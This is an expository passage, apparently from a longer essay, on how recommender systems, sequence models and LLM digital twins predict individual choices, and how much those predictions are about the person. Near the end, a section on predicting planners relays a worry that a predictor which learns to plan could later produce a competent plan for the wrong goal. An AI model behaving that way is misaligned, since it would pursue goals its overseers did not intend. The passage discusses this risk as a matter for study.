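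*Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) gives a further, mathematical reason for caution. If a system transforms all the user vectors and makes the matching change to all the item vectors, every inner product stays the same. For example, one rotation turns Ana's vector from (1.0, −0.5) into (1.0, 0.5) and the third film's from (0.8, −0.6) into (0.96, 0.28). The inner product is still 0.96 + 0.14 = 1.1, and the penalty doesn't change either, because a rotation keeps every vector the same length. Ana's second number changes sign but no forecast changes, so a negative number alone can't show that she dislikes, say, serious films. An analyst can single out one set of axes, for instance by ordering them by importance, but every rotation fits the ratings equally well. Rotation preserves the vectors' positions relative to each other, such as which viewers are close to which films.

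Researchers can combine these dimensions with listed attributes. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) models a wine buyer's preferences as the sum of the buyer's own weights on attributes such as region and grape, the wine's general popularity, and an inner product for whatever the attributes leave out. On sales data from an online retailer, the model gave better recommendations than popularity alone, especially for kinds of wine the customer had not bought before.

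### Models that read a history

Koren and colleagues also describe a version in which a viewer's vector includes a scaled sum of vectors for the items the viewer has watched or bought. The system can then calculate part of the viewer's vector from a list of past actions instead of learning that part separately for each viewer. But the sum doesn't depend on the order of the actions. A parent who watched thrillers last year and cartoons this month would have the same sum as one who watched the same titles in the reverse order.

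Sequence models take the order of actions into account and learn to predict the next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The model first turns each past event into a vector. A transformer neural network then updates each vector by mixing in information from earlier events, with weights that depend on which events seem relevant to each other. The last vector serves as the user state. The model scores each item it might recommend by taking the inner product of the user state and the item's vector, then converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the tram model and mixed logit. Three candidates that score 1.1, 0.1 and −0.9 get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

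During training, the model predicts the next event at many points in many people's histories, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next event more probable. Everyone's data change the same weights. If a camping stove often follows a tent and a sleeping bag in shoppers' histories, the model can learn this from thousands of shoppers and apply it to one who wasn't in the training data.

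*Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (Brüel Gabrielsson, 2026) studies a common design of this type, using retail searches, views, clicks and purchases. The model reads 256 events at a time, and each event can include a text description, a price, a time and other details. Across about 600 training runs, the models that performed best for a given amount of computation used only about 2 percent of their parameters to represent individual events and nearly all the rest to interpret the sequence.

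Some sequence models also receive the user's identity. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Generative Recommendation via Simple Categorical User Sequence Compression*, write the quantity to predict as

P(next item, next action | history so far, user)

Their model takes a user ID at the start of its input, so it can learn something about a particular user that isn't in the history it reads. To save computation, it condenses older events into averages by category, such as film genre, and keeps recent events in full. A model without the ID needs no parameters for a particular user. It can compute the user state when somebody opens the app and discard it afterwards. Unless the model memorized someone's records during training, the information specific to that person is in the history, not in the weights.

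### Netflix's 2026 study

Engineers call this kind of sequence model a generative recommender. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes one at Netflix, where each training cycle uses 2 trillion behavior tokens. Each token is one event and combines what the user did, the circumstances and information about the Netflix title. The paper compares models whose backbone, the part that processes the sequence, has between 2 million and 1 billion parameters.

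The study measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank. A model scores 1 if it ranks the right title first, 1/2 if it ranks it second and 1/10 if it ranks it tenth, and the measure is the average of these scores. For each of three groups of tasks, they fitted a curve to the scores of models with N backbone parameters:

P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)⁻ᵃ

N₀ and a determine how fast accuracy rises, and P₀ is the ceiling it approaches as the model grows. The table gives the ceilings and two other results from the study.

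| Task | Fitted ceiling | Loss of accuracy when the output is 48 hours old | Gain of the new system over the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-term taste** | 0.311 | At most 4% | 22.5% |
| **Short-term engagement** | 0.604 | 41% | 11.3% |
| **Viewing driven by timing or availability** | 1.075 | 18% | 7.4% |

A reciprocal rank can't exceed 1, so the 1.075 is an estimation error. The curve suggests only that the third task is highly predictable. For short-term engagement, the best models were already close to the ceiling, so making them larger would probably help little. For long-term taste, the ceiling is low, about what a model would score if it always ranked the right title third, but larger models could still improve.

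The ceilings estimate how accurate a larger model of this kind could become with a personal history and with Netflix's data and training method. The model received a history in all three tasks, so the ceilings don't show that history helps least with long-term taste and most with viewing driven by availability. When a new season of a popular series comes out, a model with no information about an individual might also do well, since a large part of the audience will watch it. Netflix describes the third group as including behavior that broad population demand helps to predict. To measure what history adds, the researchers would have had to compare the model with one that received no history.

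The accuracy lost by using old predictions is slightly more informative. Netflix, like many companies, often computes recommendations in advance and uses them later. The researchers simulated this delay by testing predictions against what people did one or two days afterwards. Predictions of short-term engagement lost 31 percent of their accuracy after 24 hours, which suggests that the latest events matter a lot for them, while predictions of long-term taste lost hardly any. But delayed predictions also miss recent changes in what is popular or available, so even these figures don't isolate the value of a person's own history.

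The last column comes from a one-week test with 1 million users, in which the new system made predictions without affecting what people saw. Its backbone had 1 billion parameters, compared with 2 million for the old one. The new system also had a different training objective and a better way of handling new titles, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from the larger backbone.

### Systems in use in late 2026

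*RecoGEM* (2026) describes the software behind a generative recommender that had run for more than nine months in search, advertising and recommendation, with an average of 400 million daily users. Such models can be small. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that the base backbone for advertising on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million users, has 160 million parameters.

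Generative recommenders can also produce more sales than older designs. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a test in which the Chinese wholesale site 1688 randomly assigned users to different recommenders from September 24 to October 9, 2026. The value of goods sold was 25.3 percent higher with a new generative recommender than with a traditional one, and 3.4 percent higher than with the site's existing generative recommender. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better use of individual histories.

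LinkedIn's recommendation system computes the user state separately, before anyone asks for a recommendation. *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads up to 180 days of a member's actions and stores a compact summary. The system aims to refresh most summaries within two seconds of new activity. When the member opens a page, a second part of the model combines the summary with about 500 to 1,200 candidate items and predicts the member's response to each. If the system can't find a valid summary, it uses an older type of model.

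In a randomized test, the new LinkedIn model raised the click rate by 6.0 percent over the previous sequence model. The improvement was 6.2 percent for members with long histories and 5.5 percent for those with short ones. Because the previous model also used members' histories, the test compares two ways of using a history, as the Netflix study does. It doesn't measure how much the history itself helps, so the similar gains don't mean that a long history adds little.

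A company can compute a user state for one purpose and reuse it for many others. *SepLRM* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which one large model processes a user's history and saves a vector for each past action. Separate models for different products and stages of recommendation then use the same saved vectors, each selecting the past actions relevant to the item it is scoring. Because the saved vectors don't depend on any particular item, ByteDance can add a new prediction task without processing the histories again.

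Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, does something similar with payment records and app use. In *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide each user's history into an earlier and a later part. One network turns the earlier part into a vector, and a language model does the same for a text description of the later part. Training moves the two vectors for the same person closer together and vectors for different people further apart. The network therefore learns to pick out the features of a person's past that distinguish their future from other people's.

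Ant Group's researchers tested the resulting vectors on tasks including risk control, advertising and finding users who match a written description. For the last task, the system turns the description into a vector and selects the users whose vectors are most similar to it. The model with a million people at 3 percent could not do this.

When the researchers trained on unprocessed histories, accuracy leveled off beyond about 30 million users and 60 days of behavior, and doubling the network from 200 to 400 million parameters made almost no difference. They attribute this to repetition, since most people's days are much alike. Converting the histories into compact codes before training allowed further gains.

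### The same model with and without a history

In each of these methods, the same trained model can make an aggregate forecast or a personalized one, depending on its input. The two-type model returns 0.32 for a visitor with no record and 0.58 for one who has clicked on four of five documentaries. Matrix factorization returns roughly the item mean for a vector of zeros and a rating specific to Ana for her vector. A sequence model also trained on empty histories can predict what people tend to do first. Given 256 events from one account, it predicts what that account's owner will do next.

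A company that has only personalized predictions can do the reverse and add them up to forecast a total, as the news site did with its click probabilities. Revelt and Train check their model in a similar way, by averaging the distributions of tastes it infers for individual customers. If the model is right, the average should match the distribution it estimated for the population.

Trained parameters therefore don't always show whether a system is aggregate. In matrix factorization they can, because they include a vector for each user. A company could delete the user vectors and keep only the film vectors, but anyone with the film vectors and a few of Ana's ratings could recalculate her vector in a fraction of a second. With a sequence model that has no user IDs, the company may have nothing to delete except the users' histories. An AI with such a model but no access to individual records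 could make only aggregate forecasts. If it obtained a log of one person's actions, it could make personalized forecasts without further training.

Even the personalized prediction of 0.58 is in one sense an aggregate forecast. Among a million visitors, about 82,000 would click on four of their first five documentaries, and about 58 percent of those would click on the next one. The model gives all 82,000 the same forecast, which is about one visitor only in the sense that the site applies it to that visitor. Fewer people share a longer record. Twenty choices between clicking and skipping allow more than a million different records, and a history of 256 detailed purchases and searches will almost certainly belong to only one person. The model then can't rely on what happened to others with the same history and has to learn which differences between people's histories matter.

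## How much of a personalized prediction is about the person

A personalized prediction can be accurate without depending much on the person. If a model predicts that Maya will rate coffee 80 out of 100, it may be right because most people like coffee. To find out how much of the prediction is about Maya, we have to separate what she has in common with other people from what sets her apart.

### Four parts of an answer

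Suppose a survey asks many people how much they enjoy various things, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each answer is the sum of four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average answer that people give to that question. The general tendency is the amount by which one person's answers lie above or below other people's across all the questions. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of a person's answer to one question that neither the item mean nor the general tendency explains, such as an unusual dislike of horror films. Noise is the part that would change if the person answered the same question again. Three of Maya's answers might break down like this:

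| | Item mean | General tendency | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Maya's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coffee** | 70 | +10 | +5 | −3 | 82 |
| **Horror films** | 30 | +10 | −20 | +4 | 24 |
| **Camping** | 50 | +10 | +15 | −1 | 74 |

A predictor that uses no information about Maya and gives everyone the item mean would forecast 70, 30 and 50. Those forecasts miss her answers by 12, 6 and 24 points, or 14 on average. A common measure of accuracy subtracts the average miss from 100, so this predictor scores 86. The correlation between its forecasts and her answers is 0.92. Both scores are high because Maya, like most people, prefers coffee to horror films.

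Researchers can remove this advantage by subtracting the item mean from both the answers and the forecasts, then correlating the remainders across all people and questions. The squared correlation is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the forecasts explain, and forecasting the item mean for everyone explains none of it.

Maya's answer about coffee deviates from the item mean by 12 points, but one answer can't show that 15 points are stable and that noise happened to take away 3. To estimate how much is stable in general, researchers ask the same people the same questions twice. If s is the stable part of a deviation and e is noise that is unrelated from one occasion to the next, then

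correlation between the two deviations = variance of s / (variance of s + variance of e)

This ratio is also the largest share of the variance that any forecast could explain, as long as the forecaster has no information that predicts the noise.

### Digital twins and the item mean

A digital twin is a language model that receives one real person's data and answers questions as that person would. Companies sell digital twins for market research, and social scientists are testing them as substitutes for survey participants. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used four public datasets to measure how well language models predict the difference between a person's answer and the item mean, which is the average answer to that question.

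One of these datasets, Twin-2K-500, contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The Megastudy contains new studies with participants from the same group. ANES is an American political survey from the 2016 election, and SocSci210 combines 210 social science experiments. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, but its exact definition differs between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

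| Dataset | Language model | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the item mean | Share of deviations the language model explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Megastudy** | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| **Twin-2K-500** | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| **ANES** | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| **SocSci210** | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In all four datasets, predicting the item mean for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. This comparison somewhat favors the item mean, which is calculated from other participants' answers to the same question. The language model didn't have those answers, so it had to estimate what people in general would say. The small shares in the last column are better evidence about individuals, because that column gives no credit for predicting the item mean correctly.

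Personalized predictions do capture some information about the person. When Ahn and colleagues scored each Megastudy participant against predictions for a different participant, the share of variance explained fell from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent in 10,000 random reassignments. GPT-4.1 explained 0.10 percent of the variance with no data about the person, 2.19 percent with demographics, and 4.44 percent with the full survey record. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 with the same records.

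Low shares like these are surprising because people's deviations in Twin-2K-500 are not mostly noise. Participants answered the 49 questions in this analysis twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2 percent of the variance in their deviations was stable. Person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8 of those percentage points, and general tendency for only 6.4. People therefore differ mainly in how they respond to particular questions, and much less in whether they give high or low answers overall.

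The language model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of that signal, and noise in the earlier answer kept it from recovering more. These proportions come from one dataset, and "stable" here means stable over about four weeks. Some participants may also have remembered their first answers, which would make their opinions look more stable than they are.

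The model recovered much more of the person-by-item signal on policy questions than on other questions. On ten questions about which policies participants supported, this signal made up 55.7 percent of the variance, and the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of it. On 29 questions outside the policy task, the signal made up 49.7 percent of the variance, but the model recovered only 0.4 points. The participants' records include their party and political ideology, which probably help with policy questions but not with most others.

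Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on human answers, made the twins look more realistic but did not make them better at distinguishing one person from another. In the Megastudy, the spread of a twin population's answers to a typical question rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the recovered person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance, and in Twin-2K-500 it fell from 5.7 to 0.5. The fine-tuned models often assigned unusual answers to the wrong people.

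*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling a set of predictions among the participants leaves the overall distribution unchanged. A researcher who checks only averages and distributions would therefore not notice if the predictions were matched to the wrong people. Forecasts can also get the average wrong but still be informative about individuals. If every forecast is 20 points too high, the forecasts may still rank people correctly, and a small sample of real answers is enough to correct the error. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioral studies from the Twin-2K-500 dataset and found that digital twins could reproduce average effects while containing little information about who differed from the average.

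A digital twin that mostly returns the average response to each item is closer to an aggregate model than its name suggests. It would be little help in finding one programmer's weaknesses, but it could still weaken an audit, as the model of a review board's votes could.

### Learning from other people's answers

Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, just as the recommender penalized large numbers in Ana's vector. For each question, they trained the regression on some participants to estimate how deviations depend on demographics, personality scores, cognitive tests and economic preferences. They then used it to predict the answers of participants left out of the training data.

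In Twin-2K-500, the regression explained 15.35 percent of the variance in deviations, compared with 5.28 percent for the language model. In the Megastudy, it explained 9.00 percent, compared with 4.44 percent. But the regression had other people's answers to the question it was predicting, which the language model lacked. The regression could learn from those answers that people with a certain personality score tend to answer a question 5 points higher than average, whereas the language model had to infer this from the question's wording. The comparison therefore doesn't show that regression makes better use of the same information.

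Uninformative records don't fully account for the language model's low score, because the records in Twin-2K-500 can explain at least 15 percent of the variance once a predictor has learned how they relate to the question. A participant's earlier answer to the same question would explain about 37 percent, the square of the 0.612 correlation between the two occasions. The ceiling is 61 percent, the share of the variance that is stable. So about three quarters of the stable variance is either missing from the records or related to them in ways that a linear regression can't find.

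Answers from a few other people can help a language model predict someone's purchases. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used 20 Twin-2K-500 participants' decisions about 20 products to learn which survey answers matter for purchases. The procedure selected two traits, restraint in spending and a liking for distinctive brands, and a rule for when each should affect the prediction. They then tested 30 new people on 20 new products. Replacing the full survey record with this short description raised a small language model's accuracy from 57 to 62 percent against one set of the participants' answers, and from 56 to 63 percent against another. The participants gave the same answer both times in 85 percent of cases.

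Recommender systems have the same advantage as the regression. When a video site predicts whether Ana will like a film, it usually has thousands of other viewers' reactions to that film. The weak results for digital twins on new survey questions therefore don't apply directly to a recommender with plenty of data on the item.

### What the headline scores mean

The accuracy figures that made digital twins well known are much higher than 5 percent. Twin-2K-500 reported that its twins were 71.7 percent accurate, which was 87.7 percent of the accuracy people achieved in reproducing their own answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this evaluation, the twins reached 89.0 percent of the participants' own accuracy, but predicting each item's mean answer for everyone reached 92.6 percent.

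The interview agents described earlier, which scored 85 percent, come from a project by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The current version of their paper tests a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and includes a baseline that a score relative to people's own consistency leaves out, which is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, this baseline matched 59.3 percent of participants' answers. The model matched 60.4 percent with only demographics and 72.8 percent with a two-hour interview and the person's answers to other survey questions. Participants matched 79.5 percent of their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

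By the older style of scoring, the best of these twins is 92 percent as accurate as the participants themselves, but always choosing the most common answer already scores 75 percent. The twins covered about two thirds of the distance between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, which is far better than Ahn and colleagues' figures would suggest. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview or with each other, so the twins weren't simply looking up the answers.

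A better model and a long interview may explain part of the difference, but the kind of question probably matters more. The General Social Survey is largely about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and a person's other opinions are a good guide to their views on these. With full data, the same twins predicted choices in economic games played for real money no better than with demographics alone. Their average errors were 0.29 and 0.27 respectively, compared with 0.21 when participants repeated the games. If the improvement came mainly from a more capable model, we would expect some improvement in the games too.

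Park and colleagues also confirm that other people's answers improve predictions. Given full personal data, an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, matched 69.0 percent of answers. Training it on other participants' answers to the same questions raised this to 75.2 percent. With the same training but only demographics for each person, it matched 62.2 percent. A good prediction thus needed both detailed information about the person and evidence of how such information relates to the question. But Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well without this training as gradient-boosted decision trees, a conventional method, did with it.

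The Megastudy, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), reports the least favorable result for personalized prediction. It compared Twin-2K-500 participants' answers with those of their digital twins on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748 with a person's full data, 0.746 with demographics only, and 0.734 with no personal data. Random answers scored 0.629. The difference between full data and demographics was not statistically significant.

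Correlations between twins' and people's answers to the same question rose more clearly, from 0.080 with no personal data to 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with full data. (The first figure is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.) Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. All four forecasts are off by one point, but only the second pair shows that one person feels less in control than the other.

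Results from two European surveys fall between these. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used data from before 2023 to predict a Dutch panel's answers from 2023 onward. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used a German panel and held back 183 randomly chosen questions from one year's survey. The table gives accuracy in percent, which is again comparable only within a row.

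| | No personal data | Demographics only | Full personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peng and colleagues, new studies** | 73.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| **Jia and colleagues, Dutch panel, GPT-5.4** | 47.8 | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| **Kinzinger and Hartmann, German panel, Qwen 3** | About 65 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| **Park and colleagues, General Social Survey** | 59.3 (most common answer) | 60.4 | 72.8 |

In the German panel, the correlation across people reached 0.590 at best, three times the Megastudy's 0.197. Because Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their test questions at random from the same survey, the twins often had the person's answers on closely related subjects. For example, a person's other answers about work and housing probably help a lot in predicting a missing one. The Megastudy's questions came from new studies on subjects as varied as luxury goods, storytelling and algorithmic hiring. In the Dutch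 panel, the twins did best on questions that nearly everyone answers alike and for people with common patterns of answers, the same cases in which the item mean works best.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, Gemma's average error was 0.49 with a person's posts and 0.47 without them. Drawing random scores from a large earlier survey gave an average error of 0.68. Random draws are an easy baseline to beat because, for a bell-shaped distribution, their average error is about 40 percent larger than that of always guessing the mean.

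GPT-4's average error on openness was about the same, 0.50, but the error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half, and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Most people in this sample were very open, so a model that gave everyone a high score would have done well on average. When the researchers supplied a person's actual personality scores instead of posts, GPT-4's answers fit the person much better for extraversion and neuroticism, but the smaller models' answers often still drifted toward the average. The study used old models, three of them with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so we can't infer much from it about what the best models of late 2026 could do with the same posts.

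### What people know about their own taste

Recommenders have other people's reactions to an item, but they may lack information that the person has. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested this with data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a university research lab. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site's homepage asked members whether they had seen a film and, if not, how they expected to rate it. Chen and colleagues compared these guesses with the ratings members later gave.

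They divide a rating into the film's general appeal, the member's generosity, the match between film and member, and noise, the same four parts as in Maya's answers. A recommender can estimate the first two well from large numbers of ratings. It can estimate the match only as far as the member's past ratings reveal it. The member may have seen the trailer or heard about the film from a friend, or may have a taste that those ratings don't reflect.

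The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings. Matrix factorization, trained on about 33 million ratings and updated with every rating the member had made before guessing, reached 0.54. A method based on similar films reached 0.56, and a combination of all the forecasts with other data reached 0.59. MovieLens's own predictions had a correlation of 0.34. Members' guesses were off by 0.61 stars on average, while the best automated forecast was off by 0.72.

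After Chen and colleagues subtracted a baseline made from the film's and the member's averages, members' guesses still had a correlation of 0.63 with what remained, compared with at most 0.47 for the recommenders. The members' advantage therefore came from more than knowing which films were good or how generously they rate. Adding the guess to all the information available to the recommenders reduced the squared error by 26 percent. Members' earlier guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film in question, so the information the guess added seems to be largely about how that particular member responds to that particular film.

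The results are less clear for ranking one member's films. When a member later rated two films differently, the member's guesses had put them in the right order 72 percent of the time, while the trained recommenders had done so 64 to 67 percent of the time. The difference is not statistically significant, but only 77 members had rated enough films for this test, so it could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points in either direction.

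The sample has other limits. Members ignored 98.8 percent of the prompts. They made 26,020 guesses, but only 551 of these (2.1 percent), from 277 members, were followed by a rating at least a day later. Those 551 are not a random sample of the guesses, because people mostly watch films they expect to like. Members later rated 10.2 percent of the films they had guessed at five stars and 0.6 percent of those they had guessed at one star. When Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of guesses that rarely led to a rating, members' guesses still correlated more strongly with their later ratings than matrix factorization's predictions did (0.75 against 0.53). This correction works only if the recorded data include whatever made people watch and rate a film.

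Making a guess might also influence the later rating. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 films that members said they had not seen but had rated at least a month earlier, typically about four years earlier. The guesses could not have affected those ratings, but still correlated with them at 0.67. The recommenders did as well or better on these films, at 0.70 and 0.73. They had much more data to work with, because the films were older and more popular and the members had rated far more films than members in the main sample had. Chen and colleagues did not test the sequence models that large companies now use, which might narrow the gap further.

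### A probability for one person

Correlations and shares of variance describe how well forecasts work over many people. They don't explain what it means for one visitor to have a 0.58 probability of clicking on a documentary, as the model with two types of visitor predicted after four clicks out of five.

The logician John Venn noticed the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person belongs to countless groups, and an event can have a different frequency in each. The visitor belongs to the site's whole audience, which clicks 32 percent of the time, and to the group with four clicks out of five, which clicks 58 percent of the time. The visitor may also belong to a group that browses after midnight and clicks 25 percent of the time. Philosophers use the term "reference class problem" for the question of which group to use.

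The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended basing a prediction on the narrowest group with reliable statistics. But the site may have good statistics on late-night visitors and on visitors with four clicks out of five, and almost none on people in both groups. A model can fill the gap with an assumption. If it assumes that each fact changes the odds of a click by its own factor, the forecast is 0.49. This number is not the observed frequency of any group, and a different assumption would give a different number. With a history of 256 events, the forecast depends almost entirely on such assumptions.

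In *On Individual Risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes two ways of connecting individuals and groups. One starts from the frequency in a group and applies it to a member, which raises the reference class problem. The other starts from a probability for each person and checks whether these probabilities fit what happens. If a model gives many people a probability of 0.58, about 58 percent of them should click. The same should hold in any subgroup chosen beforehand using the available information. A forecast of 0.32 for everyone is right for the audience as a whole but fails this test among visitors with four clicks out of five.

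Dawid had proved in the 1980s that if two forecasting methods use the same information, can both be carried out by a computer, and both pass this test for every subgroup that a computer program could select, then their forecasts must converge as the data accumulate. In this sense, a given body of information does determine a probability for each individual. But the proof doesn't provide a way to find that probability, and it applies only in the limit of unlimited data. The probability can also differ for each body of information, so two companies with different records of the same person can predict 0.3 and 0.6 and both be right.

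A probability can therefore be correct, given what the forecaster knows, without describing any lasting feature of the person. In the two-type model, every visitor clicks on documentaries with probability 0.2 or 0.6, so nobody has a click rate of 0.58. With a longer record, the forecast for this visitor would move toward one of the two rates, most likely 0.6.

Even 0.6 might be an average over things the site has not distinguished. If 60 percent of its documentaries are about nature, a visitor who clicks on all of those and no others will have a click rate of exactly 0.6. Once the model includes the subject of each documentary, the visitor's probabilities become 1 for nature documentaries and 0 for the rest. Similarly, a participant's answer from four weeks earlier couldn't predict the 38.8 percent of variance that counted as noise in Twin-2K-500, but someone who knew how the participant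 had slept or what they had just read might have predicted some of it.

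## Does an accurate predictor of choices contain a model of the chooser?

A predicted probability of 0.6 could come from a tally of past clicks or from a detailed simulation of the visitor's thoughts, and the forecast alone doesn't show which. The difference matters for a human-model restriction, because the risks of mind crime and unexpected agents depend on what happens inside the model. There is a simple argument that a good enough predictor will end up with a partial model of the person, even if its designers try to avoid both hazards by training it only on behavior and building in nothing about beliefs or desires.

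### What the best predictor has to keep track of

Suppose Ben watches two documentaries, skips the next one, and repeats this pattern forever. To predict every choice, a model has to track whether he has watched zero, one or two documentaries since his last skip. It can ignore the rest of his history. If Ben skips because documentaries tire him, the model's three states match three levels of tiredness. The model then contains a counterpart to something in Ben, even though it received only his choices.

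The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues worked out a general form of this argument, starting in the late 1980s. They count two histories, h and h′, as equivalent if everything that could follow is equally probable after both:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every possible future

A summary of someone's past can predict as well as the full record only if it distinguishes histories that are not equivalent. If it merged two of them, both would get the same forecast, which would be wrong for at least one. The smallest summary that does this therefore has one state for each group of equivalent histories. In the model with two types of visitor, for example, the 32 possible sequences of five clicks and skips form only six groups, because only the number of clicks affects the forecast.

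Neural networks can learn to track hidden states from prediction alone. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbols from artificial processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process would keep a running probability for each hidden state. Shai and colleagues found these probabilities encoded in the networks' activations, including distinctions that affect only symbols after the next one.

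A person's moods, habits and plans are also hidden states that leave traces in past behavior and affect future behavior, so the argument applies to models of people. But a model needs only the distinctions that show up in the behavior it has to predict. If Ben enjoys the first documentary of each pair more than the second but watches both, a model can perfectly predict what he watches without representing his enjoyment.

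Real predictors are imperfect, and they can also ignore distinctions that rarely affect choices. Suppose one model always assigns probability 1 to the choice a person makes, and another does the same except for one choice in a thousand, where it assigns 0.5. The second model's average log loss is only 0.0007 higher. Few tests would detect the difference, even if that one choice reveals more about the person than the other 999.

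### The same behavior from different causes

Ben may skip programs because he shares the television with a flatmate who picks every third one, not because he is tired. The same three states would still predict his choices perfectly, but they would correspond to whose turn it is. If the flatmate moved out, Ben would keep skipping programs only if tiredness were the cause. Records from before the move fit both explanations, so a model trained on them cannot distinguish the two and does not need to represent either.

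In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block concluded that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

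A behavioral predictor could work in the same way, as a table that gives the probability of each next action after every possible history. If the probabilities were right, it would be an optimal predictor. It would also satisfy the argument about states, since histories with different futures would have different entries. But it would not perform anything like a step of reasoning, so distinguishing histories is not enough for a mental model of a person.

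The table can be built only for the shortest histories. For histories of 256 events, each with a thousand possibilities, it would need 10⁷⁶⁸ entries, more than anyone could collect the data to fill. A real predictor has to generalize from the histories in its training data to new ones, and one way to do so is to find the compact rules that generate people's behavior. Block's example therefore doesn't show that a practical predictor will have nothing in common with the person. How much they have in common depends on how simple a rule can account for the person's behavior, and a rule with three states was enough for Ben's.

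### Predicting someone who plans

Simple rules are least likely to be enough to predict people's choices when those people make plans. In an online exchange, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor and a commenter discussed whether a model must be able to plan to predict a planner. Taylor was restating an argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but was not fully convinced by it. A model could in principle predict a person by simulating the physics of their brain, but this would take far too much computation. A more practical method is to work out what the person wants and then search for a good way to achieve it, in which case the model itself would be planning.

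The commenter replied that an approximate, learned model could predict most behavior while falling far short of a whole brain. On this view, designers don't need to build a faculty for planning into the model, just as they don't need to build a faculty for weather into a weather model.

Taylor answered that it depends on how long the person thinks. Shallow patterns might predict what someone will say after a minute. But someone who spends two weeks on a hard mathematical problem breaks it into parts and keeps deciding which part to work on next. To predict the result with a realistic amount of computation, a model also has to select the calculations worth doing. Its planning is then at least as competent as the person's, although its intermediate steps may be quite different.

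They came to agree that a network could learn to plan just by learning to predict, without its designers understanding how. They still disagreed about whether designers need a deep theory of planning to make such a predictor safe. Taylor worried about a model that plans very well but is mediocre at working out people's goals. Such a model might predict correctly during training and later produce a competent plan for the wrong goal as its forecast of what a person would do.

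Most of the behavior studied in this field is closer to the one-minute case. Clicks, purchases and choices in laboratory experiments take seconds, and researchers' best evidence about what predictors contain concerns these choices.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, the most ambitious predictor of this kind, as a step toward a unified theory of the mind. The researchers transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. In a typical transcript, a participant reads about two slot machines, presses a key, finds out how many points it won, and chooses again. The researchers then added a small set of parameters, 0.15 percent of the original number, to the language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained them to predict the participants'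 responses.

They compared Centaur with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A standard one for slot machines stores an expected value V for each machine and updates it after every reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

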